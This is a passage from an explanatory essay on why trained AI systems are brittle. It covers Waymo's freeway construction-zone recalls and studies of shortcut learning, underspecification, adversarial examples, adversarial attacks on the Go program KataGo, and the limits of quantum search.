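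*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six newer models met the standard on any task either, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. A model's average across benchmarks was therefore a poor guide to how well it would do this work.

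Some of the shortfall may come from unfamiliar tasks, but much of it looks like poor judgement. The models reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. They also tended to stop after their first attempt. A model that does this has hardly searched, so the size of the search space cannot be what limited it. It might do better by trying several approaches, but only if it could identify the best result.

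## What do driverless cars show about rare events?

Driverless cars operate among people who have not agreed to test them, and regulators record many of their failures. Driving is therefore a demanding practical test of how digital AI handles unfamiliar situations, and critics often cite it.

### The long-tail argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks contrasts roads with chess in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. Only certain pieces can appear on a chessboard, so programs could deal with the special cases in chess by brute force. On a road, a driver may meet a blizzard, a tumbleweed or a flying sheet of styrofoam. Each is rare, but there are too many kinds of rare event for anyone to list. Statisticians call such a collection of rare cases a long tail.

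People handle these surprises with knowledge they did not get from driving. Brooks argues that unless an AI system has similarly general abilities, its developers must train it for each of a million rare events, even with more computing power. He proposes restricting where AI systems operate. He does not blame digital hardware, and unlike Gildert, he does not argue that robots need consciousness for such situations.

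Experience of rare events accumulates slowly, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are a million kinds of rare event, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. It would then meet a rare event of some kind about every 1,000 miles. After 271 million miles, a fleet would have met only about 24% of the kinds, so roughly three-quarters of the rare events it met next would be new. Meeting 90% of the kinds would take 2.3 billion miles.

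This is a large number of miles, but exponential growth arises only when conditions combine. If 30 unusual conditions, such as heavy rain or a broken traffic light, can each be present or absent, there are about a billion combinations. But if each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 99.7% of moments involve at most two of them, and there are only 466 such combinations. Training examples can therefore cover nearly all driving while missing nearly all combinations. In the remaining moments, about one in 300, the car has to combine things it learned separately.

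### Why a good average can hide bad failures

Crash statistics mostly measure how a car handles frequent events. Suppose that ten miles in every million involve a very unusual situation. A driverless car has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary driving, and a 1% chance of an injury crash on each unusual mile. The unusual miles add 0.1 crashes, for a total of 0.7. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes over the same million miles, but only a 0.1% chance of one on each unusual mile.

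The car is then ten times as dangerous as human drivers in unusual situations, yet it has 81% fewer injury crashes overall. If engineers made it perfect on the unusual miles, the reduction would rise only to 84%. A passenger deciding how to get home should care about the overall figure, but the ten unusual miles matter more for the argument about brittleness.

### Waymo's safety record

The figure of 3.77 comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

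| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counted its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that federal regulators require. For human drivers, it used police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures also show an 82% reduction without any such correction, so it cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

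Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and its method has passed peer review. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is a lower bar than an attentive driver would be. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day and includes little driving in snow. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The most important limit here is that the comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways.

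An outside check supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes, and the researchers had to judge which ones a person would have reported. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage, because companies do not have to disclose it.

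Waymo argues that a fleet of its size regularly meets hazards that an individual driver seldom sees, such as another car running a red light, and that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars handled them badly. This is convincing for hazards frequent enough to affect the crash rate, but the rate gives little evidence of how the cars handle situations as rare as the ten miles in the example.

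### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began running driverless taxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and issued a recall to update the software on 3,871 cars.

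It gave the causes of the May incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and programmed them to slow down there. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

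The problem came back in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

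On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It had allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

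Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it. A car stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer when traffic passed between them, drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

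Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have appeared in its injury figures even if those figures had included freeways. It is unclear whether human drivers do better. Researchers would need to know how many freeway miles Waymo's cars drove and how often people drive into closed lanes.

These failures support Brooks's claim that each special case takes a surprising amount of general ability to fix. They don't quite support his argument about events that nobody can list, because highway agencies plan construction zones in advance and mark them with signs and cones, and Waymo's engineers had already worked on this exact problem. School buses are another example of a special case that is hard to fix. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. The Straits Times'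 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that regulators are now investigating further violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

The evidence for exponential search as the cause is much weaker. In the crash with the officer, the car failed to act on an instruction it had already obeyed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, in which cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. A car that has detected deep water does not need to compare billions of plans to decide to stop. Cars might have failed to recognise construction zones because cones and signs can be arranged in many ways, which would fit the data version of the argument, but Waymo's filing gives no evidence of this.

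If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars running the same program are likely to make the same mistake. That may be why seven of them entered closed lanes on one day. Shared software also lets a company correct a fault across its whole fleet. Waymo updated all its driverless cars in two weeks in June, though that update did not end the problem.

### Preparing for events that seldom happen

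Simulation lets developers practise an event that a car might meet only once in a billion miles. They can replay a recorded scene thousands of times with, say, a faster lorry or a wetter road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes had already happened, so the engineers knew what to simulate.

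Programs can also generate scenarios by combining conditions that no car has recorded together, and neural networks can create entire scenes. This solves the problem for the situations the generator produces, provided that the simulated people and vehicles behave realistically. It does not help with situations that the engineers did not anticipate and the generator does not produce.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes a rare event that would be easy to overlook. A delivery truck had stopped on his steep street in San Francisco with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, while Brooks stood in its way to protect the delivery driver. He thought any human driver would have understood that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have turned round.

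Developers are trying to supply this kind of understanding with large pretrained models. These models learn from huge collections of text, images and video before they learn to drive, so they may already be able to recognize a pallet and predict how people will unload it. If that ability carries over to driving, developers will not have to train a car for every rare event separately. Of these methods, only this one addresses Brooks's argument directly, because he makes an exception for systems with general abilities. The results for CLIP, which learned from varied web images, give some reason for optimism. However, a model in a car must respond within about a second, and even leading models misread pictures. Waymo's crash figures combine many software versions, so they do not show how much such models help.

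With remote assistance, a car in a difficult situation sends images to a worker, who tells it how to proceed. Waymo does not disclose how often this happens, though Brooks reports a common belief that it happens every few miles. Remote assistance avoids the problem of rare events instead of solving it, and it works only while few cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour, about 17 workers can handle them. If every traffic light goes dark and each car needs a minute of help every five minutes, the same cars need 200 workers.

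San Francisco had such a failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections. But some cars first sent a person a request for confirmation, and the requests piled up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company, reports that cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and that one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would need less confirmation.

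Restricting the operating area avoids rare events more completely. Waymo's interim remedy for closed lanes does this, and GSMinfo also reports that San Francisco keeps robotaxis away from large public events. Such restrictions are sensible engineering, and Brooks recommends them, but success inside the restricted area is not evidence that a system can cope outside it.

A car can also respond safely to some events without understanding them. The rule "if unsure, slow down and stop" covers many kinds of surprise without a training example of each. But stopping can cause problems, as the power cut showed, and on a freeway it can be dangerous. The rule also works only if the car detects that something is wrong. Waymo's cars often did so at the dark traffic lights and requested help, but in the spring construction zones they could carry on at speed.

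## What else could make trained systems brittle?

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, but nobody has identified an enormous search that they would have needed to do to make the right decision. Researchers have proposed several other causes of brittleness, most of which concern how a model learns. These causes lead to different predictions than exponential search does about when a system will fail and what would help.

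### A cue that happened to match

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that happened to match the label in its training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched the label, it did no better than random guessing.

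Three rules fitted the training pictures. One used shape, one used position, and one counted white pixels, which worked because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures singled out the rule people had in mind. The task had only two categories and one object per picture, so a combinatorial explosion can't explain the failure. Training pictures with both shapes in all four places would have made position useless as a cue. Using a convolutional network would also have done so, because it detects the same patterns everywhere in an image.

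In a more serious case, a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 80% of the patients scanned have pneumonia, and half from one where 10% do. A model that always gives the more common answer for each hospital is right 85% of the time without examining the lungs. More scans from the same two hospitals would not reveal the mistake.

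Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. They also describe an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, so shortcuts are not unique to digital machines.

### Models that differ only where nobody looked

Underspecification is harder to notice than a misleading cue, which a developer may be able to spot and remove. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those models may behave quite differently outside that domain.

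D’Amour and Heller (2021), two of the researchers, describe the main experiment in a later article, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*. The team trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and the same photographs, varying only the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its examples. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more on some kinds of corrupted ones, such as pixelated or blurred images. A good result on one kind of corruption was also a poor guide to results on another.

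The team found similar variation in medical models. The seed affected how well a model for eye disease handled images from a new type of camera, and how well a model for skin conditions worked on different skin types. Ordinary testing misses such differences because the test set contains few or no relevant cases.

This rival explanation is the closest to the data version of the argument from exponential search, because in both cases the training examples don't determine the right answer. But all 50 models had the same data and the same amount of computation, so a shortage of either doesn't explain why some performed better than others under a given corruption. A developer worried about blur, low contrast and pixelation can add three tests. The number of tests would grow exponentially only if these conditions interacted so strongly that every combination needed its own test.

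### Patterns that people don't use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model fail. Deep Learning with Python describes a network that classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after such a change.

The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score for the wrong category, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises that score. If the score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with weights of equal size, these shifts change it about 390 times as much as random shifts of the same size, which mostly cancel out. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and the attacker doesn't have to try combinations of changes to get it.

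Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such attacks exploit patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the label. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training photograph slightly until a network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

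| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered photographs | 95.3% |
| A wrong category chosen at random | 63.3% |
| The same wrong category for every photograph of a kind | 43.7% |

Random guessing would score 10%. In the third row, a network that learned the visible shapes would have learned to give wrong answers, so the new network must have picked up the faint patterns that the alterations introduced. These patterns also occur in real photographs. If different networks learn the same patterns, that would explain why an attack designed for one often works on another.

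The patterns may be somewhat familiar to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images.

Such patterns do not explain every attack either. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, checked whether attacks on one network also changed the answers of four others, which differed only in their seeds. Some attacks hardly affected the other networks, so they exploited a blind spot of one network. Flipping, cropping or slightly recolouring these images restored the right answer about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95% of the time. Blind spots accounted for a sizeable share of attacks that made very small changes to the image, while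 attacks that made larger changes mostly used the shared patterns.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with the correct labels to the training data. Crawford and colleagues found that it protected against both kinds of attack until the changes became large. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed removing the fragile patterns from the training images instead. Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment and tested the resulting network with attacks that could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. The network was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the cleaned images still contained fragile patterns.

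### Stable networks that training misses

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that, for certain problems, accurate networks that resist such attacks exist, but standard training produces unstable ones.

Their theorem concerns yes/no questions about inputs with at least two numbers. A developer fixes the number of layers and the number of units in each layer before training. For infinitely many such questions, and suitable distributions of inputs, the following all hold with high probability. Some network of the chosen size answers every training and test example correctly, but every network of that size gives wrong answers close to some of those examples. A single tiny change to at most two of the input numbers is enough to make the answers to several examples wrong at once. A network of a different size is both accurate and stable around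 all of the examples.

The guarantee applies only if the total number of training and test examples is at least

C × max{p^(−3), q^(3/2) × [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)}.

Here p is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, q is the number of examples that one change spoils, N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the layers between input and output, and C is a constant. With two such layers of 100 units and q = 10, the second term is about 33 million. With ten layers, it is more than 10^31, so unless C is tiny, we can't use the theorem to draw conclusions about a deep network trained on any realistic amount of data. The theorem also doesn't show that recognising photographs or understanding language is among the problems it covers.

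Where it applies, the theorem counts against blaming digital hardware. It covers every network of the chosen size, whatever its weights and however someone found them, and the instability doesn't come from storing those weights as 0s and 1s. The stable network is made of the same simple units, so a digital computer could run it too. The practice of fixing the network's size in advance has to change. Bastounis and colleagues add that the unstable networks succeed by using a feature that matches the labels well but is itself unstable, much as Ilyas and colleagues found in experiments.

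Their second theorem, however, shows that there are networks that solve a standard training problem almost perfectly, but that no algorithm can compute with a probability above one half, even if it uses random choices. This limit applies to algorithms in general, including those run on digital computers. But it differs from exponential search, because extra time would not remove it.

### Integrals with one number changed

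Mathematics provides a cleaner test than photographs, because a rule determines the right answer and a computer can check it. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) examined a transformer that another team had trained to find integrals. To check an answer, a program differentiates it and compares the result with the original function. On the standard tests, at least one of the model's ten best answers was right 95.6% to 99.6% of the time.

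The model could integrate 26x^42 but not 88x^42, although both require dividing the coefficient by 43 and raising the power by one. Welleck and colleagues measured such failures with coefficients between 1 and 100, a range the training data covered. They counted a problem as a failure if none of the answers they checked was right.

| Function to integrate | One answer checked | Ten checked | Fifty checked |
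|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁x^42 | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| A problem the model had solved, multiplied by k | 16.3% | 5.8% | 5.4% |

For the logarithm, the model only has to copy the coefficients into a template. For the cosine and the exponential, it has to divide one coefficient by the other, which it had not learned to do reliably. Checking more answers removed every failure for x^42 but only about half of the failures for the exponential. Extra search therefore helped when the right answer was already near the top of the model's list.

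Some failures look more like what the critics predict. The model integrated x^209 and x^764 correctly but failed on their sum. There are far more possible sums than single terms, so no training set can include them all. But the sum requires only two easy integrals and an addition. The model also failed to integrate the constant −241, which has no parts to combine and whose integral is −241x. A missing or unreliable rule explains both failures. The network had only six layers, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

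### Weights that stop changing

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. In Deep Learning with Python, François Chollet argues that this is why such models handle novelty badly. He compares a trained model to a static database, since it can retrieve and blend stored patterns but can't add new ones. For a few months after its release, for instance, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The internet contains many copies of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo, and the model repeated the familiar answer.

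Chollet proposes that models adapt while they work on a problem. A system can adjust some of its weights using the examples in the task, or it can search through possible solutions and test them. He thinks the models failed partly because they searched too little, which is nearly the reverse of the argument from exponential search. However, he does not regard brute force as intelligence, and he wants systems that efficiently recombine what they have learned.

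Kriuk calls a system narrow if people have to change it whenever its circumstances require different behaviour, and he regards brittleness as the result. By this definition, a large language model is mostly narrow, because people write its prompts, retrain it and repair it. He wants systems that choose their own structure and training settings. His monograph reports no experiments, and his definition is more about who changes the system than how often it fails.

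The strongest argument for blaming frozen weights is what Kriuk and others call concept drift, in which the right answer changes. A spam filter trained last year hasn't learned this year's frauds, however well it learned last year's. But fixed weights don't prevent all adaptation. A processor's circuits are fixed too, yet it can run programs written after it was made. A language model can likewise use new information in its prompt or its own notes, and the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from keeping a model's reasoning between moves without changing its weights.

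### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go helps to separate these explanations, because the strongest Go programs already search heavily. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, uses a neural network to guide its search, as AlphaGo does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

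The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. The program was weak enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudged. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost a large group of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

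More search helped KataGo against the attacker, but very inefficiently. With about 4,000 search steps per move, it won roughly 3% of its games. With ten million, about 2,400 times as many, it won 28% of 50 games, but that much search takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

This result partly supports the critics. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so no program can search them all and every program must have some weaknesses. KataGo also needed an extremely large amount of search to overcome a bad judgement. But the size of the game doesn't explain why KataGo had this particular weakness, since people can explain how to avoid it to a novice, who searches far less. KataGo misjudged one type of position, and its search used the same faulty network to evaluate the moves it examined.

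Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The updated program resisted the original attacker, but a retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps per move.

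For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps and 4% when it used 4,096. Another attacker, trained for longer, won 42% even at 65,536 steps. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original idea. People found them all about equally easy to counter, but the program had to learn to counter each one almost separately.

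The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because the original design might have made the program focus too much on small areas of the board. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect the training method. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who builds such positions, so it can play millions of games without correcting a flawed rule for judging them. This resembles shortcut learning, because the rule works in nearly all practice games but fails outside them.

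### What more data, search or learning would do

The explanations differ most in the remedies they favour.

| Explanation | More data of the same kind | More search per answer | Continued learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential search | Helps, but at a rapidly rising cost | Helps, but at a rapidly rising cost | Helps only near situations already met |
| Shortcut learning | No help | Helps if something can expose the wrong answer | Helps if new examples break the cue |
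| Underspecification | Little help | Little help | Helps if developers test the right conditions |
| Patterns people don't use | No help | Little help | Helps if it includes altered inputs |
| Fixed network size (instability theorem) | No help, and may do harm | Not covered | No help unless the network can grow |
| Frozen weights | Little help | Helps, as a form of adaptation | Helps |

The evidence on data suggests that brittleness depends more on what the training examples contain than on how many there are. D'Amour and Heller report that image models pretrained on 300 million photographs still varied with the random seed in much the same way on corrupted images. Adding variety has worked better than adding quantity, as it did for CLIP. This doesn't rule out the exponential explanation, because someone still has to supply the variety, but a few well-chosen examples can sometimes replace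 an enormous number of ordinary ones.

Search has helped most when a system could check its answers independently. Differentiation gives an exact check on an integral, and Lean gives one on a proof. KataGo has no such check until the game is nearly over. The integration model often had the right answer among its first fifty candidates, so it only needed a check to find it. If the amount of search were the whole problem, a reliable check would not have been enough, because the system would still have had too many candidates to examine.

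Continued learning has a mixed record. Chollet reports that every top entry in the 2024 ARC Prize contest adapted during the test, by further training or by search. Without such adaptation, making language models about 50,000 times larger between 2019 and 2025 raised their scores on the original ARC-AGI only from 0% to about 10%. In Go, defending against a known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as the defence. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the first software fix.

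A model that keeps learning may also lose old skills, because training on a new task changes weights that an earlier task depended on. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Kriuk lists it among the problems that researchers have only partly solved. Tseng and colleagues' Go defender largely avoided it. Its training data included games from every earlier round, and it kept beating the old attackers while it learned to resist new ones.

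## Would brains, analog machines or quantum computers escape the limit?

None of these remedies needs a new kind of machine. A critic who blames digital hardware for brittleness has to name something that handles unfamiliar situations better and explain how it avoids the exponential search that is infeasible on a digital computer. The usual candidates are quantum computers, analog machines and the human brain.

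### Gildert's conscious robots

Suzanne Gildert worked on quantum computers at D-Wave, a Canadian company, and founded two robotics companies before starting Nirvanic, which aims to build conscious AI. She told Orban that after twenty years of driving, people can steer down a highway almost without awareness, but they become fully conscious of driving as soon as something strange happens. She infers that consciousness is for situations that habit doesn't cover. On this view, a factory robot that repeats one task doesn't need consciousness, and a self-driving car might need it only now and then. She expects that a household robot trained on millions of examples of washing up would fail to rescue a baby from a fire.

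Gildert also argues that trial and error works in Go because the program has a score to improve, whereas nobody can write down a score for keeping a house tidy. This is a real difficulty, but developers have partial substitutes for a score, such as training a second model on people's ratings of the results. Her example suggests that people become more conscious when something unfamiliar happens, but it doesn't show that a machine has to be conscious to cope with the unfamiliar.

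The quantum part of her theory draws on Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who proposed that consciousness comes from quantum effects in microtubules, protein structures inside cells. Standard quantum theory gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. Gildert suspects that the results stop being random when they matter for a decision in the world. She accepts that this would mean quantum theory is incomplete.

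In the interview she makes no claim about exponential search. Her company, Nirvanic, comes closest in *What is quantum consciousness?*, which suggests that quantum effects may let the brain weigh a vast number of options in a split second, but does not mention exponential growth in computation. *Quantum Agents* (2025), by contrast, says that agents on ordinary computers rely on heuristics because of combinatorial explosion, and proposes quantum computing to help with search.

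### A robot with five qubits

Gildert chose the quantum theory partly because she thinks it is easy to test. Researchers can control the same robot with a quantum computer or an ordinary one and compare its behaviour. New Atlas' *'Spark of Life' demo puts quantum chips in control of AI robot* describes a 2025 demonstration in which a small four-legged robot sent webcam images to a D-Wave machine, which sent back an action about twice a second. The choice of action depended on five qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Each qubit gives 0 or 1 when measured, so there were 2^5, or 32, possible actions.

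A learning robot normally tries some actions at random, and Nirvanic proposes to replace this randomness with quantum measurements. Gildert planned to collect a million choices and compare those made by the quantum computer with those made by a simulation on an ordinary computer. If they differed, she would check whether the difference helped the robot learn.

A million choices are enough to reveal a small preference. If all 32 actions were equally likely, each would come up about 31,250 times, give or take 174. But a faulty qubit would also make some actions more common than others. If a slight calibration error made each qubit give 1 on 51% of measurements, the action coded 11111 would come up about 34,500 times, far more than chance would explain, even with no purpose behind the choices. A fairer test would run the same quantum computer twice, once with the robot carrying out the chosen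 actions and once with the choices ignored, because Gildert's theory predicts a difference only when the choice matters.

Gildert announced preliminary data at a 2025 conference. Her summary, in The Science of Consciousness' *Plenary Abstracts* (2025), gives no figures and does not make clear whether the choices deviated from random. In early 2026 Nirvanic still said on its website that it had made no scientific claims, and it does not appear to have published results since. So there is no evidence yet that quantum control changes how a robot behaves, let alone that it helps in unfamiliar situations.

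A theoretical result makes the project harder to justify. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) argues that an agent must build a model of its surroundings, use it to predict the results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Comparing actions requires copies of the model, but quantum theory forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device turned 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Given a superposition, a state that combines 0 and 1, it would produce a combination of 00 and 11, whereas two real copies would also include 01 and 10. Adlam and colleagues argue that even unlimited copies wouldn't be enough, because no purely quantum operation can compare the options and reliably act on the best.

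Gildert's robot also contains ordinary electronics, so this result doesn't rule it out. But she would have to explain what the quantum part adds once ordinary circuits have done the modelling. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of the world. So coping with novelty seems to depend on modelling the world, which a purely quantum system does badly.

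### Factoring and optimisation

Spiropulu and Neven make a stronger case for quantum computers, based on particular calculations. They estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on an ordinary supercomputer but only hours on a quantum computer far larger and more reliable than today's. They argue that AI on ordinary computers could not close this gap, because the training and computation it needed would grow exponentially with the number of bits.

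That claim is slightly too strong, because the best published method for ordinary computers takes more than polynomial time but less than exponential time. Their evidence is that nobody has found a fast method in about fifty years of trying. Similar failures supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI models refuted it in October 2026.

Quantum computers can factor numbers quickly because the problem contains a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat. Raising 7 to half the cycle's length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a 2,048-bit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to list. A quantum computer can find its length because the contributions of wrong answers largely cancel out during the calculation. Nobody has found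 a comparable pattern in problems such as driving through snow for the first time.

Combinatorial optimisation problems, such as scheduling deliveries, are closer to what the critics have in mind. Spiropulu and Neven report that quantum computers can often reach a solution of a given quality in about the square root of the usual number of steps (a quadratic speedup), and sometimes in exponentially fewer. But they note that speedups larger than quadratic are established only for very specific optimisation problems.

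Quantum computers do not simply try every answer at once. Describing the state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers, and a single operation can change all of them, but as Spiropulu and Neven point out, a user can put in or read out only a polynomial number of bits. If the qubits hold a superposition of every setting of the lamp's switches, measuring them gives one setting at random, which is no better than a guess.

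### Grover's algorithm

In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that can search with far fewer tests than an ordinary computer. Suppose that exactly one setting of 100 switches lights a lamp, and that you can only find it by testing settings. An ordinary computer may need up to 2^100 tests, while Grover's algorithm needs about 2^50.

The algorithm uses amplitudes, the numbers that quantum theory assigns to possible results. Squaring an amplitude gives the probability of that result. At the start, every setting has an amplitude of 2^(−50), so the chance of measuring the right one is 2^(−100). Each round tests the whole superposition at once and changes the sign of the right setting's amplitude, which puts it far below the average. The round then reflects every amplitude about the average, moving it the same distance to the other side, so the right setting's amplitude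 ends up above the average. That amplitude grows by about 2 × 2^(−50) in each early round. After about 9 × 10^14 rounds, it is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly give the right setting.

At a billion rounds a second, that would take ten days, compared with 40 trillion years for trying every setting. But a quantum computer that has to correct its errors might run only a thousand rounds a second, and would then need about 28,000 years. For 300 switches, even the faster machine would need more than 10^28 years. The algorithm halves the exponent, so it can handle twice as many switches in the same number of steps, but the growth is still exponential.

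No quantum algorithm can do substantially better at this task. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in the 1990s that any quantum search of N unstructured possibilities needs a number of tests proportional to √N. The squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1, so without information about where the answer is, a quantum computer can give the possibilities an average amplitude of at most about 1/√N. Each test therefore changes the state only slightly, and it takes about √N tests for these changes to add up to a reliable answer.

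The proof doesn't cover problems with structure that an algorithm can exploit, but ordinary computers can exploit structure too. Schöning's random method for 3-SAT needs about 1.333^n attempts, which grows more slowly than the 1.414^n tests of a plain Grover search. Combining the two gives about 1.155^n, which is still exponential. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis run on ordinary computers and eventually beat all of these, but only on problems far too large to matter in practice.

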